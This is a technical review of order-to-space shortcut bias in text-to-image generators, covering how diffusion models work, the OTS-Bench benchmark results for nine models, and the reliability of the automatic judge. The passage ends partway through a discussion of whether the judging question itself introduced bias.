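# Shortcut learning in generative image models: prompt cues that override grounded evidence

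## Background: image generators, prompts and shortcuts

Text-to-image models produce pictures from written descriptions, or prompts. They learn from very large collections of captioned images, picking up the habits of the people who wrote the captions as well as what objects look like. The models apply some of these habits as rules, even when the prompt or the facts require something else. Researchers treat such failures as a form of shortcut learning, a term better known from work on image classifiers.

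On a standard clock face, the 9 is on the left and the 3 is on the right. Image generators asked for the digits 3 and 9 on a clock often draw the 3 on the left, apparently because the prompt names it first. In *Order Is Not Layout*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this order-to-space bias, meaning that the order in which a prompt mentions things determines their left-to-right arrangement or who does what.

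### How a prompt becomes a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models. Their training consists of one exercise, repeated many millions of times: take a real picture, mix it with random noise, and have a neural network estimate the noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, write the noisy picture at step $t$ as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

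Here $x_0$ is the original picture, $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise of the same size, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number that falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises from 1 to the last step, which is 1,000 in their experiments. At low $t$ the picture is nearly intact, and at the highest $t$ almost none of it remains. As the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) points out, the network's target is all the noise added to the clean picture so far, not just the noise from the latest step.

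To generate a picture, the program works in reverse, starting from pure noise. At each denoising step, the network estimates the noise in the picture and the program removes a fraction of it. Ho and colleagues observed that large-scale features appear first and details last. They also stopped the process partway and completed the same unfinished picture several times. The completions shared only broad features if much noise was left, but differed only in fine detail if little was left. Which of two animals stands on the left is a broad feature, so the early steps probably decide it.

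Few image generators work directly on pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and restore a picture, and then run the whole diffusion process on the compressed version. In a common setting, a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers in each cell. The grid keeps the picture's two-dimensional arrangement, so its left side corresponds to the left side of the final picture.

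Software splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a text encoder turns them into a sequence of vectors, one per token. Stable Diffusion, the best-known model of the type that Rombach and colleagues introduced, takes its encoder from CLIP, an earlier network trained to match pictures with captions. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), this encoder has about 123 million parameters, compared with some 860 million in the image network. Its successor, SDXL, has two text encoders (Podell, English and colleagues, *SDXL*, 2023). Developers later turned to the language model T5 and, most recently, to the large language models behind chatbots (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, *i1*, 2026). In all these encoders, a token's vector depends on the surrounding text as well as the token itself, so the vector for "dog" in "a cat and a dog"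 differs somewhat from the one in "a dog and a cat".

With the prompt included, the training loss of Rombach and colleagues is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $z_0$ is the compressed training image, $y$ is its caption, and $\tau(y)$ is the set of vectors the text encoder produces from the caption. The compressed image with noise at step $t$ is $z_t$, the added noise is $\epsilon$, and the network's estimate of that noise is $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of squared differences, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over training pairs, noise draws and steps.

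The loss measures only how close the estimate is to the true noise. Any feature of the caption that improves the estimate lowers the loss, whether it is a word's meaning or its position in the sentence. If the object named first in the caption is on the left in most training pictures, a network that favours that arrangement will make smaller errors on average than a neutral one.

Inside the image network, the words meet the picture in cross-attention layers. These compute

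$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$ holds a query vector for each location in the picture, and $K$ and $V$ hold a key and a value vector for each token of the prompt. The network computes $Q$ from image features, and $K$ and $V$ from text vectors, by multiplying them by matrices learned in training. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how well each location matches each token, and $d$, the length of a query or key, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax function then turns each location's scores into weights that add up to one, and the location receives a mixture of the values with those weights. For example, a location where an ear is forming might take most of its mixture from the value for "cat".

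This formula does not link a token's position in the prompt to a position in the image. Reordering the token vectors without altering them would not change the layer's output. In models of this design, word order can therefore influence layout only through the information the text encoder has put in the vectors and how the image network has learned to use it.

The image network comes in two main designs. A U-Net works mainly by convolution, passing small filters over the picture at several resolutions, with attention layers in between. Stable Diffusion and SDXL use U-Nets. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) introduced the diffusion transformer, which cuts the compressed picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. A 32 by 32 grid cut into two by two patches becomes a sequence of 256 tokens. Peebles and Xie used class labels instead of prompts and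 concluded that the U-Net's built-in assumptions were not crucial to performance.

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the transformer behind Stable Diffusion 3. It processes text and image tokens in a single attention operation, called joint attention, so information flows both ways. The image therefore changes the text vectors from layer to layer, whereas plain cross-attention leaves them fixed. Zeng and colleagues report that most leading systems are now diffusion transformers, some with cross-attention and some with joint attention.

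They also report that these systems mostly train by flow matching, in which the path from picture to noise is often a straight line and the network estimates the direction of travel along it. The difference matters little here because, as Esser and colleagues show, the flow-matching loss is the noise-prediction loss with a different weight on each step.

One more ingredient acts at generation time. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, worked with pictures that carry a class label, such as a breed of dog. They train a single network both with and without the label, by replacing it with an empty one in a random share of cases. In a text-to-image model the prompt takes the place of the label. At each denoising step the program then combines two estimates:

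$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)$$

In this formula, $c$ is the encoded prompt, $\varnothing$ the empty prompt, $w$ the guidance strength and $\tilde\epsilon$ the estimate that the program uses (the step number is omitted). With $w=0$, the formula gives the ordinary estimate. The formula can also be written as $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + (1+w)\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)]$, which shows that guidance multiplies the difference the prompt makes by $1+w$. Peebles and Xie use this second form and write $s$ for $1+w$.

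Ho and Salimans present guidance as a trade-off between the quality of individual pictures and the variety of the set. Guidance multiplies the whole difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt, including any part due to word order, so a mild preference for one layout could in principle become a strong one. Zeng and colleagues used a fairly high guidance scale of 12 in their controlled experiments.

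### Shortcuts, cues and grounded evidence

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks, whose test data resemble the training data, but fails under more demanding conditions. For example, a classifier may reliably recognise cows on grassland but miss a cow on a beach because it has learned to detect grass, which appeared with cows in most of its training pictures.

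The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines shortcuts more formally. A correlation is spurious if it links the target to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a shortcut arises when a model bases its output on a spurious correlation. Relevance depends on the task. The background of a photograph, for example, would be relevant if the aim were to sort birds by habitat. Word order in a prompt is also relevant for some purposes and not others. In "a mouse chasing a cat", only the word order shows which animal is chasing, so a model that ignored it would perform worse. But the correlation between the order in which the animals are named and their left-to-right position in the image is spurious.

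The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those introduced when someone assembles a dataset. Waterbirds live near water, but a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of collection. Image generators can pick up both kinds. Cats chase mice more often than mice chase cats, which is a correlation in the world. If captions of cats and dogs tend to mention the left-hand animal first, that correlation comes from how people describe pictures, not from anything about the animals.

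Image generators can learn shortcuts as classifiers do, though one might expect them to be less prone to it. Geirhos and colleagues trace the problem in part to discriminative learning, in which a network can rely on any feature that separates the classes, without representing what a whole cow looks like. An image generator has to draw the whole cow, but it must also infer from a few words where things go and what they do, and it can use correlations in place of understanding to do so. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) explicitly draws this parallel, reporting that diffusion models often fail on prompts that combine concepts in ways that contradict the correlations in their training data.

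A cue is the feature of the prompt that the shortcut depends on, such as which noun comes first. Grounded evidence is whatever should determine the image instead.

Sometimes that evidence is the wording, as when the prompt describes a mouse chasing a cat. In other cases it is a fact about the world. The clock prompt contains no word for left or right, but clocks have only one layout, and so do the pedals of a car, with the brake to the left of the accelerator. In image-to-image generation, where the model receives a picture along with the prompt, the picture can also supply evidence. If the picture shows a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and the prompt describes the dog sleeping and the cat jumping, the wording determines what each animal does and the picture determines where it is, regardless of which animal the prompt mentions first.

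### Defaults and overrides

A default is a choice that a model habitually makes when the prompt leaves the matter open. For example, the prompt "a cat and a dog" does not specify a layout, and a model might always draw the cat on the left. No single picture is wrong, and a user who wants only one may never notice, but a larger set of pictures will lack variety because they all share the same arrangement. Image editing has defaults too. Given a picture of two animals and the instruction that one of them is sleeping, a model may nearly always show the left one asleep.

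The prompt "3 and 9 on a clock" determines the layout, because a standard clock face has the 3 on the right and the 9 on the left. If a model puts the 3 on the left because the prompt mentions it first, the word-order cue has overridden the grounded evidence and the picture is wrong.

The same rule can produce both results, as well as correct pictures. A model that always puts the first-named thing on the left will draw a correct clock for "9 and 3", so a correct clock does not prove that the model used any knowledge of clocks. A wrong clock does not prove an override either, since a model that doesn't know where the 3 belongs would also get some clocks wrong. But ignorance alone would not make the errors depend on which digit the prompt names first.

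A prompt can fix some details of a picture and leave others open. "A boy is chasing a girl" specifies who chases whom but not which way they run. Either direction is correct, so always putting the boy on the left is a default. A picture of the girl chasing the boy is an error wherever they stand.

### Layout, roles and attributes

Left-right layout, as in the clock, concerns only which thing is on which side. Role binding is the assignment of who acts and who is acted upon. Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, study it with prompts such as "mouse chasing cat". They point out that the mouse has to be behind the cat and also face forward, lean into the run and look at the cat. Models tend to draw the cat chasing the mouse instead, a failure Malakouti and Kovashka call role collapse.

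Order of mention cannot be the cue here, because the mouse comes first in the prompt and a rule that gave the first-named animal the active role would have produced the right picture. The likelier cue is the combination of words, which mostly appears with the familiar scene in the training data. Zhang and colleagues do find role errors that follow order of mention, but in image editing. Given an input picture and a prompt in which a teacher points at a student, the model can show the wrong person pointing because it follows the order of the words instead of the picture.

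Attribute binding means attaching a property or state to the right object. One test prompt from Zhang and colleagues describes a laptop that is powered on beside a tablet that is powered off. The laptop's screen should be lit and the tablet's dark. If the model lights the tablet's screen instead of the laptop's, the image still contains both devices and both states but pairs them wrongly, so a test that only checked whether each was present would miss the error.

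## Order of mention as a layout rule: how it is measured and how strong it is

Measuring the word-order cue requires pairs of prompts that differ only in which thing is mentioned first. The scenes must also have a known correct layout, so that one prompt in each pair matches it and the other conflicts with it. Zhang and colleagues built such a benchmark, OTS-Bench (short for order-to-space), and tested nine image generators on it. No other benchmark appears to isolate the effect, so estimates of its size come almost entirely from their March 2026 paper.

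### The four settings

OTS-Bench has 4,300 test cases, which combine 138 entities with 172 actions or states. The entities are 64 people (32 occupations, each in a male and a female version), 25 animals and 49 everyday objects. The actions and states include waving, wagging a tail and having a cracked screen.

About half of the cases give the generator only a prompt. The rest also give it a picture of two entities side by side, which Zhang and colleagues call the seed image, and an instruction for changing it. Each half includes homogenization cases, which leave the outcome open and test for a default, and correctness cases, which have a right answer.

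| Setting | Cases | Example | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image, homogenization | 1,700 | "a cat is standing and a dog is standing" | Which animal is on the left |
| Text-to-image, correctness | 400 | "digit 3 and digit 9 on a standard clock face" | Whether the 9 is on the left |
| Image-to-image, homogenization | 1,100 | Cat on the left, dog on the right; "one animal is sleeping" | Which animal is asleep |
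| Image-to-image, correctness | 1,100 | Cat on the left, dog on the right; "dog is sleeping and cat is jumping" | Whether each animal does what the prompt describes |

Every correctness case has an aligned and a reversed version, and the correct result is the same for both. For the clock, the 9 comes before the 3 in the aligned prompt and after it in the reversed prompt. For the picture with the cat on the left, the aligned prompt is "cat is jumping and dog is sleeping", and the reversed prompt swaps the two clauses. If accuracy differs between the versions by more than chance, word order is the cause.

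For the 400 text-to-image correctness cases, Zhang and colleagues had three AI agents compile pairs of things with a fixed left-right order in the real world. One agent proposed pairs, another criticised them, and the third wrote up the remaining pairs in a standard format, citing a checkable source such as the QWERTY keyboard layout, an anatomy atlas or a traffic code. After 20 rounds, the agents had pairs from nine domains: keyboards, anatomy, vehicle controls, navigation signs, physics, cartography, musical instruments, sports and architecture. The researchers then checked every pair by hand.

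### From pictures to scores

A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, looks at each picture and returns a single digit. For an open text-to-image prompt it first checks that the picture contains exactly the two subjects, both recognisable, and that they stand side by side and not one behind or above the other. A picture that fails this check counts as invalid and drops out of the score. From the remaining pictures, Zhang and colleagues compute

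$$\mathrm{Hom} = 100\cdot\left|\frac{N_L - N_R}{N_L + N_R}\right|$$

where $N_L$ is the number of pictures with the first-named entity on the left and $N_R$ the number with it on the right. The score runs from 0 for an even split to 100 for a fixed side. It can look more extreme than the split behind it: the share of pictures on the favoured side is $(100+\mathrm{Hom})/2$ per cent, so a score of 80 means a split of 90 to 10.

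Because of the absolute value, the score does not show which side the model favours. A generator that always drew the first-named entity on the right would also score 100. The correctness cases settle the direction. Their score is plain accuracy over valid pictures,

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{correct}}+N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

which Zhang and colleagues report separately for aligned and reversed prompts. In the text-to-image cases, a model that always put the first-named thing on the left would get 100% of the aligned prompts right and none of the reversed ones. A model that drew every layout correctly would score 100% on both, and one that placed things at random would score about 50% on both.

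For open edits, the homogenization formula is the same, but $N_L$ now counts the pictures in which the left-hand entity of the seed image takes on the new action. Zhang and colleagues treat a high score here as another form of order-to-space bias. This is doubtful because the instruction "one animal is sleeping" names neither animal, so there is no order of mention to follow and the score measures only an editing default.

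### Results for nine models

Four of the nine generators have open weights: SDXL, its later relative Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5), FLUX-dev from Black Forest Labs, and Qwen-Image from Alibaba. The other five are commercial services: DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image from OpenAI, Midjourney v7, Kling-v2 from Kuaishou, and the first version of Google's Nano Banana, officially Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. DALL-E 3 has no image-to-image results.

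| Model | Text-to-image homogenization | Text-to-image aligned (%) | Text-to-image reversed (%) | Image-to-image homogenization | Image-to-image aligned (%) | Image-to-image reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 52.6 | 83.3 | 23.6 | 55.8 | 73.5 | 62.2 |
| SD3.5 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 21.1 | 38.4 | 79.5 | 71.8 |
| FLUX-dev | 88.8 | 79.8 | 24.7 | 42.6 | 84.3 | 76.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 91.6 | 81.8 | 28.2 | 83.4 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
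| DALL-E 3 | 70.4 | 87.7 | 18.2 | – | – | – |
| Midjourney v7 | 86.8 | 90.2 | 21.7 | 63.2 | 87.3 | 82.1 |
| Kling-v2 | 77.2 | 93.6 | 14.1 | 82.6 | 81.3 | 75.6 |
| GPT-Image | 86.4 | 79.5 | 15.3 | 35.4 | 94.4 | 79.6 |
| Nano Banana | 81.0 | 93.2 | 17.6 | 51.8 | 96.3 | 91.9 |

SDXL has the weakest default on open text prompts, but its score of 52.6 still means that one arrangement appears in about 76% of pictures. Qwen-Image's score of 91.6 corresponds to about 96%. The two oldest models, SDXL and DALL-E 3, both from 2023, have the two lowest scores. The nine models differ in almost every respect, so this comparison cannot explain the pattern, but nothing in the table suggests that the default weakened as image generators improved.

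A homogenization score can also reflect preferences unrelated to word order. The two example prompts printed by Zhang and colleagues that pair a person with an animal both name the person first (an architect and a goat, a police officer and a goat). If the other 198 human-animal prompts do the same, a model that tended to put people on the left would score high on them regardless of how it used word order. The aligned and reversed prompts avoid this problem because they swap the order and keep everything else the same.

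On real-world layouts, the nine models' accuracy ranges from 79.5% to 93.6% on aligned prompts and from 14.1% to 28.2% on reversed prompts. Every model therefore scores well below the 50% expected from guessing when the prompt is reversed. Kling-v2 has the highest aligned accuracy and the lowest reversed accuracy, so a test that used only aligned prompts would rank it as the best at these layouts.

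When the models also receive a picture, reversed accuracy rises to 62.2–91.9%, and the gap to aligned accuracy shrinks to 4.4–14.8 points. All eight models still do better when the prompt names the left-hand entity first, and with 1,100 cases per version, sampling error accounts for only two to four points. GPT-Image has the widest gap, although its aligned accuracy of 94.4% is the second highest.

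### Separating the effect of order from the effect of grounding

High aligned accuracy, like a single correct clock, is weak evidence of grounding. Taking the two accuracies together gives a better idea. If $A$ is aligned accuracy and $R$ is reversed accuracy, both in per cent, then

$$\text{order effect} = A - R \qquad\qquad \text{grounding effect} = A + R - 100$$

Zhang and colleagues report the difference, which they call "degradation". They do not report the grounding effect, so the values below come from applying the formula to their published accuracies.

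The reasoning behind the formulas is as follows. Suppose that a text-to-image model arrives at each layout in one of three ways. In a share $o$ of pictures it puts the first-named thing on the left, whatever the facts. In a share $g$ it draws the correct layout, whatever the order. The remaining pictures are a coin toss, and half of them come out right. This gives

$$A = o + g + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - o - g) \qquad\qquad R = g + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - o - g)$$

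These definitions give $o = A - R$ and $g = A + R - 100$. For FLUX-dev with text input alone, $o$ is 55.1 and $g$ is 4.5, and the remaining 40.4 is the coin-toss share. For FLUX-dev with an input image, where the order rule assigns actions by order of mention rather than placing whatever is named first on the left, $o$ is 7.5 and $g$ is 61.1.

| Model | Text-to-image: order effect | Text-to-image: grounding effect | Image-to-image: order effect | Image-to-image: grounding effect |
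|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 59.7 | 6.9 | 11.3 | 35.7 |
| SD3.5 | 63.7 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 51.3 |
| FLUX-dev | 55.1 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 53.6 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 66.9 |
| DALL-E 3 | 69.5 | 5.9 | – | – |
| Midjourney v7 | 68.5 | 11.9 | 5.2 | 69.4 |
| Kling-v2 | 79.5 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 56.9 |
| GPT-Image | 64.2 | −5.2 | 14.8 | 74.0 |
| Nano Banana | 75.6 | 10.8 | 4.4 | 88.2 |

In the text-to-image columns, the grounding effect is always less than a fifth of the order effect. The high aligned accuracies therefore come mostly from the shortcut, which gives the right layout when the prompt is aligned. GPT-Image has a negative grounding effect, which would mean that it drew the wrong layout slightly more often than the right one, averaged over the two orders, but chance could explain this. If each accuracy is based on 400 pictures, the grounding effect has a margin of error of about four to six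 points in either direction, and several of the positive values are barely larger than that.

These calculations assume that the two influences add, so that word order shifts accuracy by the same number of points however much the facts contribute. That may be wrong, because a strong order effect could leave little room for anything else, and the calculations would then understate what the facts contribute. One check is to repeat them with log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a correct picture), a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Half the difference between the two log-odds then measures order, and half their sum measures grounding. FLUX-dev gets 1.24 for order and 0.13 for grounding from text alone, compared with 0.24 and 1.44 with an input picture. Nano Banana gets 2.08 and 0.54 from text alone. Its grounding effect is about a quarter of its order effect on this scale,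 compared with a seventh in the table, but order still dominates.

An average over 400 pairs can also hide fixed layouts that cancel out. A model might draw every keyboard correctly and every compass backwards, in either order of mention. Its grounding effect over those two scenes would be zero, so the formula would treat both layouts as random even though the model always drew them the same way. This may be happening in Qwen-Image, which has the strongest default of all the models on open prompts but the smallest order effect where a real-world layout exists. Its grounding effect of 10.0 accounts for only a small part of the difference. Fixed layouts for particular scenes could explain the rest, but so could a failure of the left-right rule to carry over from two animals in a field to small parts of a larger object.

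With an input picture, the grounding effect is several times the order effect in every model. This may not be due to the picture alone, because the prompts also differ. "Dog is sleeping and cat is jumping" states which animal does what, whereas the clock prompt leaves the model to infer the layout from general knowledge. The editing model also starts with both animals in place and has to change only what they are doing. OTS-Bench has no condition that separates the effect of the picture from the effect of explicit wording.

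In *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 22 text-to-image models on 1,200 pairs of prompts, without an input picture. One prompt in each pair gives an object's position from the viewer's standpoint. On the simplest of these prompts, which place one object relative to another, GPT-Image put the object in the right position 88.4% of the time, Nano Banana 85.0%, Qwen-Image 73.0% and FLUX-dev 50.0%. The same models scored between 15.3% and 28.2% on the reversed prompts of OTS-Bench. The exact differences mean little because the prompts and the scoring differ. Some of the positions in Gu and colleagues' prompts are in front or behind, and they count a missing object as an error, which hurts weaker models. Still, most of these models can usually put an object on the side that the prompt names, but they mostly fail when they have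 to infer the side from a fact about the scene.

Across the 22 models, accuracy in that test averaged 63.2% when the prompt placed the object on the left and 63.0% when it placed it on the right. If the prompts named the two objects in the same order in both cases, as matched templates normally would, a strong order rule should have made one side easier. Stating the side therefore seems to remove most, though perhaps not all, of the effect of order. Zhang and colleagues show a few failures of this kind, including a compass with E and W swapped even though the prompt gave the correct side for each, but they do not count how often this happens.

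### How reliable are the scores?

Nearly all the figures depend on the automatic judge. To choose it, Zhang and colleagues had experts label 2,400 pictures, 400 for each of the six scores in the results table, and compared four candidate models with them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct matched the experts on 2,170 pictures, so $p_o$ is 0.904. With $p_e$ at 0.492, kappa is 0.81, which is high for this kind of task. Estimates varied widely with the choice of judge. On the same pictures, the four candidate judges' estimates ranged from 54.9 to 97.1 for text-to-image homogenization and from 2.4% to 24.3% for reversed accuracy.

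Using a judge from the Qwen family was some cause for concern, because *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that an earlier member, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, described the left-hand content of a picture first in 97% of cases when the instructions left the order open. This habit need not cause mistakes about where things are, and the expert labels suggest that it caused few here. Aligned accuracy was 82.0% and reversed accuracy 9.2% by the experts' labels, compared with 85.3% and 12.5% by the judge's, which are both 3.3 points too high. The order effect is 72.8 with either set of labels, but the grounding effect is −2.2 with the judge's and −8.8 with the experts'. If the main results contain the same error, even the small text-to-image grounding effects are overestimates.

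Zhang and colleagues describe the validation pictures as a uniform sample of the nine models' output, but the judge's homogenization score on them is 94.2, higher than its score for any single model in the main results and above the nine-model average of 79.9. Chance is an unlikely explanation with 400 pictures per score. The sample probably contained more clear-cut cases than the full set, so the judge's agreement with people may be somewhat lower on the rest.

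The judge's instructions also treat the left and right entities differently, but only for open edits. If both entities show the new action, the judge should credit the left-hand one when it shows the action more clearly, but there is no matching rule for the right-hand one. This did no visible harm in the validation set, since the judge's homogenization score for edits was 63.9 and the experts' was 68.7.

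Invalid pictures are another possible source of error. In the validation set, the experts rejected 239 of the 2,400 pictures and the judge rejected 353. The judge's extra rejections do not favour either outcome, since it rejected about 6% of the pictures under each of the experts' two valid labels. The exclusions could reverse the main finding only if they were far more common among the reversed prompts. If 15% of Qwen-Image's pictures for those prompts were invalid, roughly the judge's overall rate, and all of them actually had the correct layout, reversed accuracy would rise from 28.2% to about 39%, still below the 50% expected by chance.

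One rejection rule could work against the models, however. The judge must reject any picture with "additional irrelevant subjects" besides the pair, and a normal clock face has ten other numbers. Most people would not call those numbers irrelevant, and at least one picture for the clock prompt passed as correct, but a strict reading would reject any picture of a complete, ordinary clock.

Leaving out invalid pictures also hides another effect of word order. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) describes a test of 400 prompts of the form "a cat and a dog", with pairs drawn from 17 animals. At least one animal was missing from 67.5% of the pictures, and 46.0% showed only the first-named animal. When the names were swapped, 47.0% showed only the animal that now came first. OTS-Bench would discard all of these one-animal pictures, although order of mention decided which animal appeared in them,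 a more drastic effect than a change of sides.

### Are the real-world layouts really fixed?

The reversed prompts are a fair test only if each pair has one correct layout, as clock digits and car pedals do. Some of the other prompts that Zhang and colleagues print are less convincing. One asks for a younger plant and a mature plant side by side in soil, which have no correct order. Another asks for the up and down arrows on an elevator panel, which are usually one above the other. A third asks for a progress bar with 0% on the right and 100% on the left, the opposite of the usual convention. The judge rejected the printed pictures of the plants and the arrows, so those particular pictures caused no problem. But a different model might well draw the two plants side by side, and the judge would mark that picture right or wrong against an arbitrary answer.

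A pair without a correct layout adds nothing to the measured grounding effect, because no fact could make one arrangement more likely. If a fifth of the 400 pairs were like this, the true grounding effect on the rest would be the measured effect divided by 0.8, which is 5.6 instead of 4.5 for FLUX-dev and 14.9 instead of 11.9 for Midjourney. The order effects would still be several times larger. Only a very large number of such pairs would change that, and the manual check makes so many improbable.

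A subtler difficulty is that some prompts contain the words "left" and "right" as parts of names. One includes "a left-turn indicator and a right-turn indicator" on a dashboard. A model that put the left-turn arrow on the left might be using what it has learned about dashboards, or it might be matching the word "left" to the left of the picture. OTS-Bench counts both as grounding. Gu and colleagues found that such word-matching is common. When an object such as a person faces the viewer, its own left is on the right of the picture, but the models put the target on the side of the picture named by the word 74.1% of the time. Word-matching produces correct layouts on dashboards, but it can produce wrong ones in anatomy, another of the benchmark's domains, when the person faces the viewer.

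The agents that compiled the pairs were also told to look for scenes likely to bring out the bias, and the critic scored each draft on how well it would expose failures. They appear to have relied on general expectations rather than the output of the nine models, so the pairs were not selected outright on the results. But the 400 pairs were still chosen because the rule seemed likely to fail on them, so the benchmark does not measure how often the rule spoils pictures in ordinary use.

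The editing cases in which one entity acts on another have a different problem. Zhang and colleagues say that reversing a prompt leaves the roles unchanged. This is easy when the prompt describes two separate actions, because the clauses can be swapped. But reversing "the chef is patting the model on the shoulder" without changing the roles requires the passive: "the model is being patted on the shoulder by the chef". The paper's examples are all active, with the actor first. If the whole set is like that, the left-hand person acts in the aligned prompts and the right-hand person acts in the reversed ones. Part of the gap between them could then come from a tendency to give actions to the left-hand figure, of the kind that the open edits measure. The image-to-image order effects, though small, may therefore be overestimates.

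### Newer models and other kinds of order

The nine models tested on OTS-Bench are no longer current. The GPT-Image model it tested is the first in its line, and OpenAI now lists that model as deprecated. In November 2026, Lin and Wang (2026) were testing GPT Image 2.6 in *Can Image Generators Hold a Scene Together When Space Is Broken Apart?* As of December 2026, nobody appears to have replicated OTS-Bench or published results on it for a newer generator. Zhang and colleagues show examples of similar behaviour in video generation but give no scores.

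Newer models follow stated positions better. In the test by Gu and colleagues, GPT-Image-2 satisfied both the stated position and the required orientation of the objects in 68.2% of pictures, compared with 33.3% for its predecessor. Most of that gain came from orientation. On the simplest prompts, the two models placed objects about equally well, at 87.7% and 88.4%. Because those prompts state the side, the results cannot show whether GPT-Image-2 still puts the first-named object on the left when the prompt leaves the side open, and the order effect in current systems is unknown.

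There is even less evidence for editing and for generation from several reference pictures. *MultiBind* (2026) measures how often generators mix up the people they are asked to combine in one picture, for instance by giving one person's features to another. Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 were among the strongest models tested, while Qwen-Image-Edit and OmniGen2 frequently swapped or blended people. *MultiBind* shows that attributes still end up on the wrong subject in models newer than those in OTS-Bench, but it does not connect these errors to the order of the prompt or of the reference pictures.

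Two other projects varied the order of something other than words. *LILAC* (2026) puts several specific subjects into one picture using LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained separately for each subject. Its developers composed eight groups of three subjects in three different orders. The score for preserving subject identity stayed between 0.82 and 0.85, and the score for matching the prompt between 0.69 and 0.71. With only eight groups, a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

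*OmniXRef* (2026) describes a video editor that accepts several reference images or clips, each in a numbered slot. When its developers swapped two references between slots and changed nothing else, the result remained stable. They attribute this to assigning references to slots at random during training, so that a slot's number carried no information about its contents. The order of nouns in captions written by people is not randomized in this way, so it may carry information about the image.

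## Where the order cue comes from, and what happens when the link is broken

If image generators learned to put the first-named thing on the left, they most likely learned it from their training captions. Zhang and colleagues looked for the pattern in two public collections of captioned web images, LAION-2B-en-aesthetic and DataComp-Large. These collections are stand-ins for the training data of the nine models tested on OTS-Bench, since most of that data is unpublished.

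### Order of mention in web captions

Software first discarded captions that looked like spam or had an abnormal length. A grammatical parser then selected those with two noun phrases joined by "and" or by a preposition such as "near", "beside" or "with". Both nouns had to belong to one of seven categories of visible things, such as animals or vehicles. The program then downloaded the pictures and removed duplicates, images with extreme proportions and anything smaller than 100 by 100 pixels.

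Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the vision-language model that also judges OTS-Bench, checked each remaining picture in two stages. It first assessed whether both things were visible, clearly separate and side by side, rather than stacked or one behind the other. For pictures that passed, it then judged which of the two, A or B, was on the left.

The thing named first was on the left in 89.2% of 23,020 pairs from LAION and 87.2% of 10,150 pairs from DataComp. With samples this large, the sampling error is less than one percentage point either way.

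These percentages apply only to captions that passed the filters. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many captions they started with, so the share of the training data that contains such clear pairs is unknown. They also pool different constructions. In "a man and a woman" neither person has priority, but in "a man with a dog" the writer may have put the man first because the picture is mainly of him.

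*Getting it Right* (2024) reports that words such as "left" and "right" are scarce both in COCO, whose captions come from paid annotators, and in LAION's web captions. Order of mention is therefore often the only clue in the text to who stands where. With an 89.2% match between order and layout, knowing the order removes about half of the uncertainty about the layout (0.51 of one bit).

### Could the checking question have produced the result?

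If A always stood for the first-named thing, any bias toward answering "A" would have inflated the percentages. Zhang and colleagues do not describe swapping the letters or comparing the answers on these web pictures with human labels.

The worry is reasonable, because vision-language models do favour certain labels and positions. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas, 2025) found that a small Qwen model favoured the letter A on easy questions and whichever option came first on hard ones. New labels alone would not solve the problem. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), arbitrary codes replaced the letters, but a Qwen model choosing among several images still picked the first one in 51.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% for an even spread.

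Choosing the best of several similar images, however, is a matter of taste, while the left-right question usually has an obvious answer. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (Zhang, 2026, a different Zhang) is a closer guide and includes Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct itself. Reversing the list of options changed 5.3% of the model's answers on CV-Bench, a set of visual questions, and 32.5% on MMMU, a much harder set.

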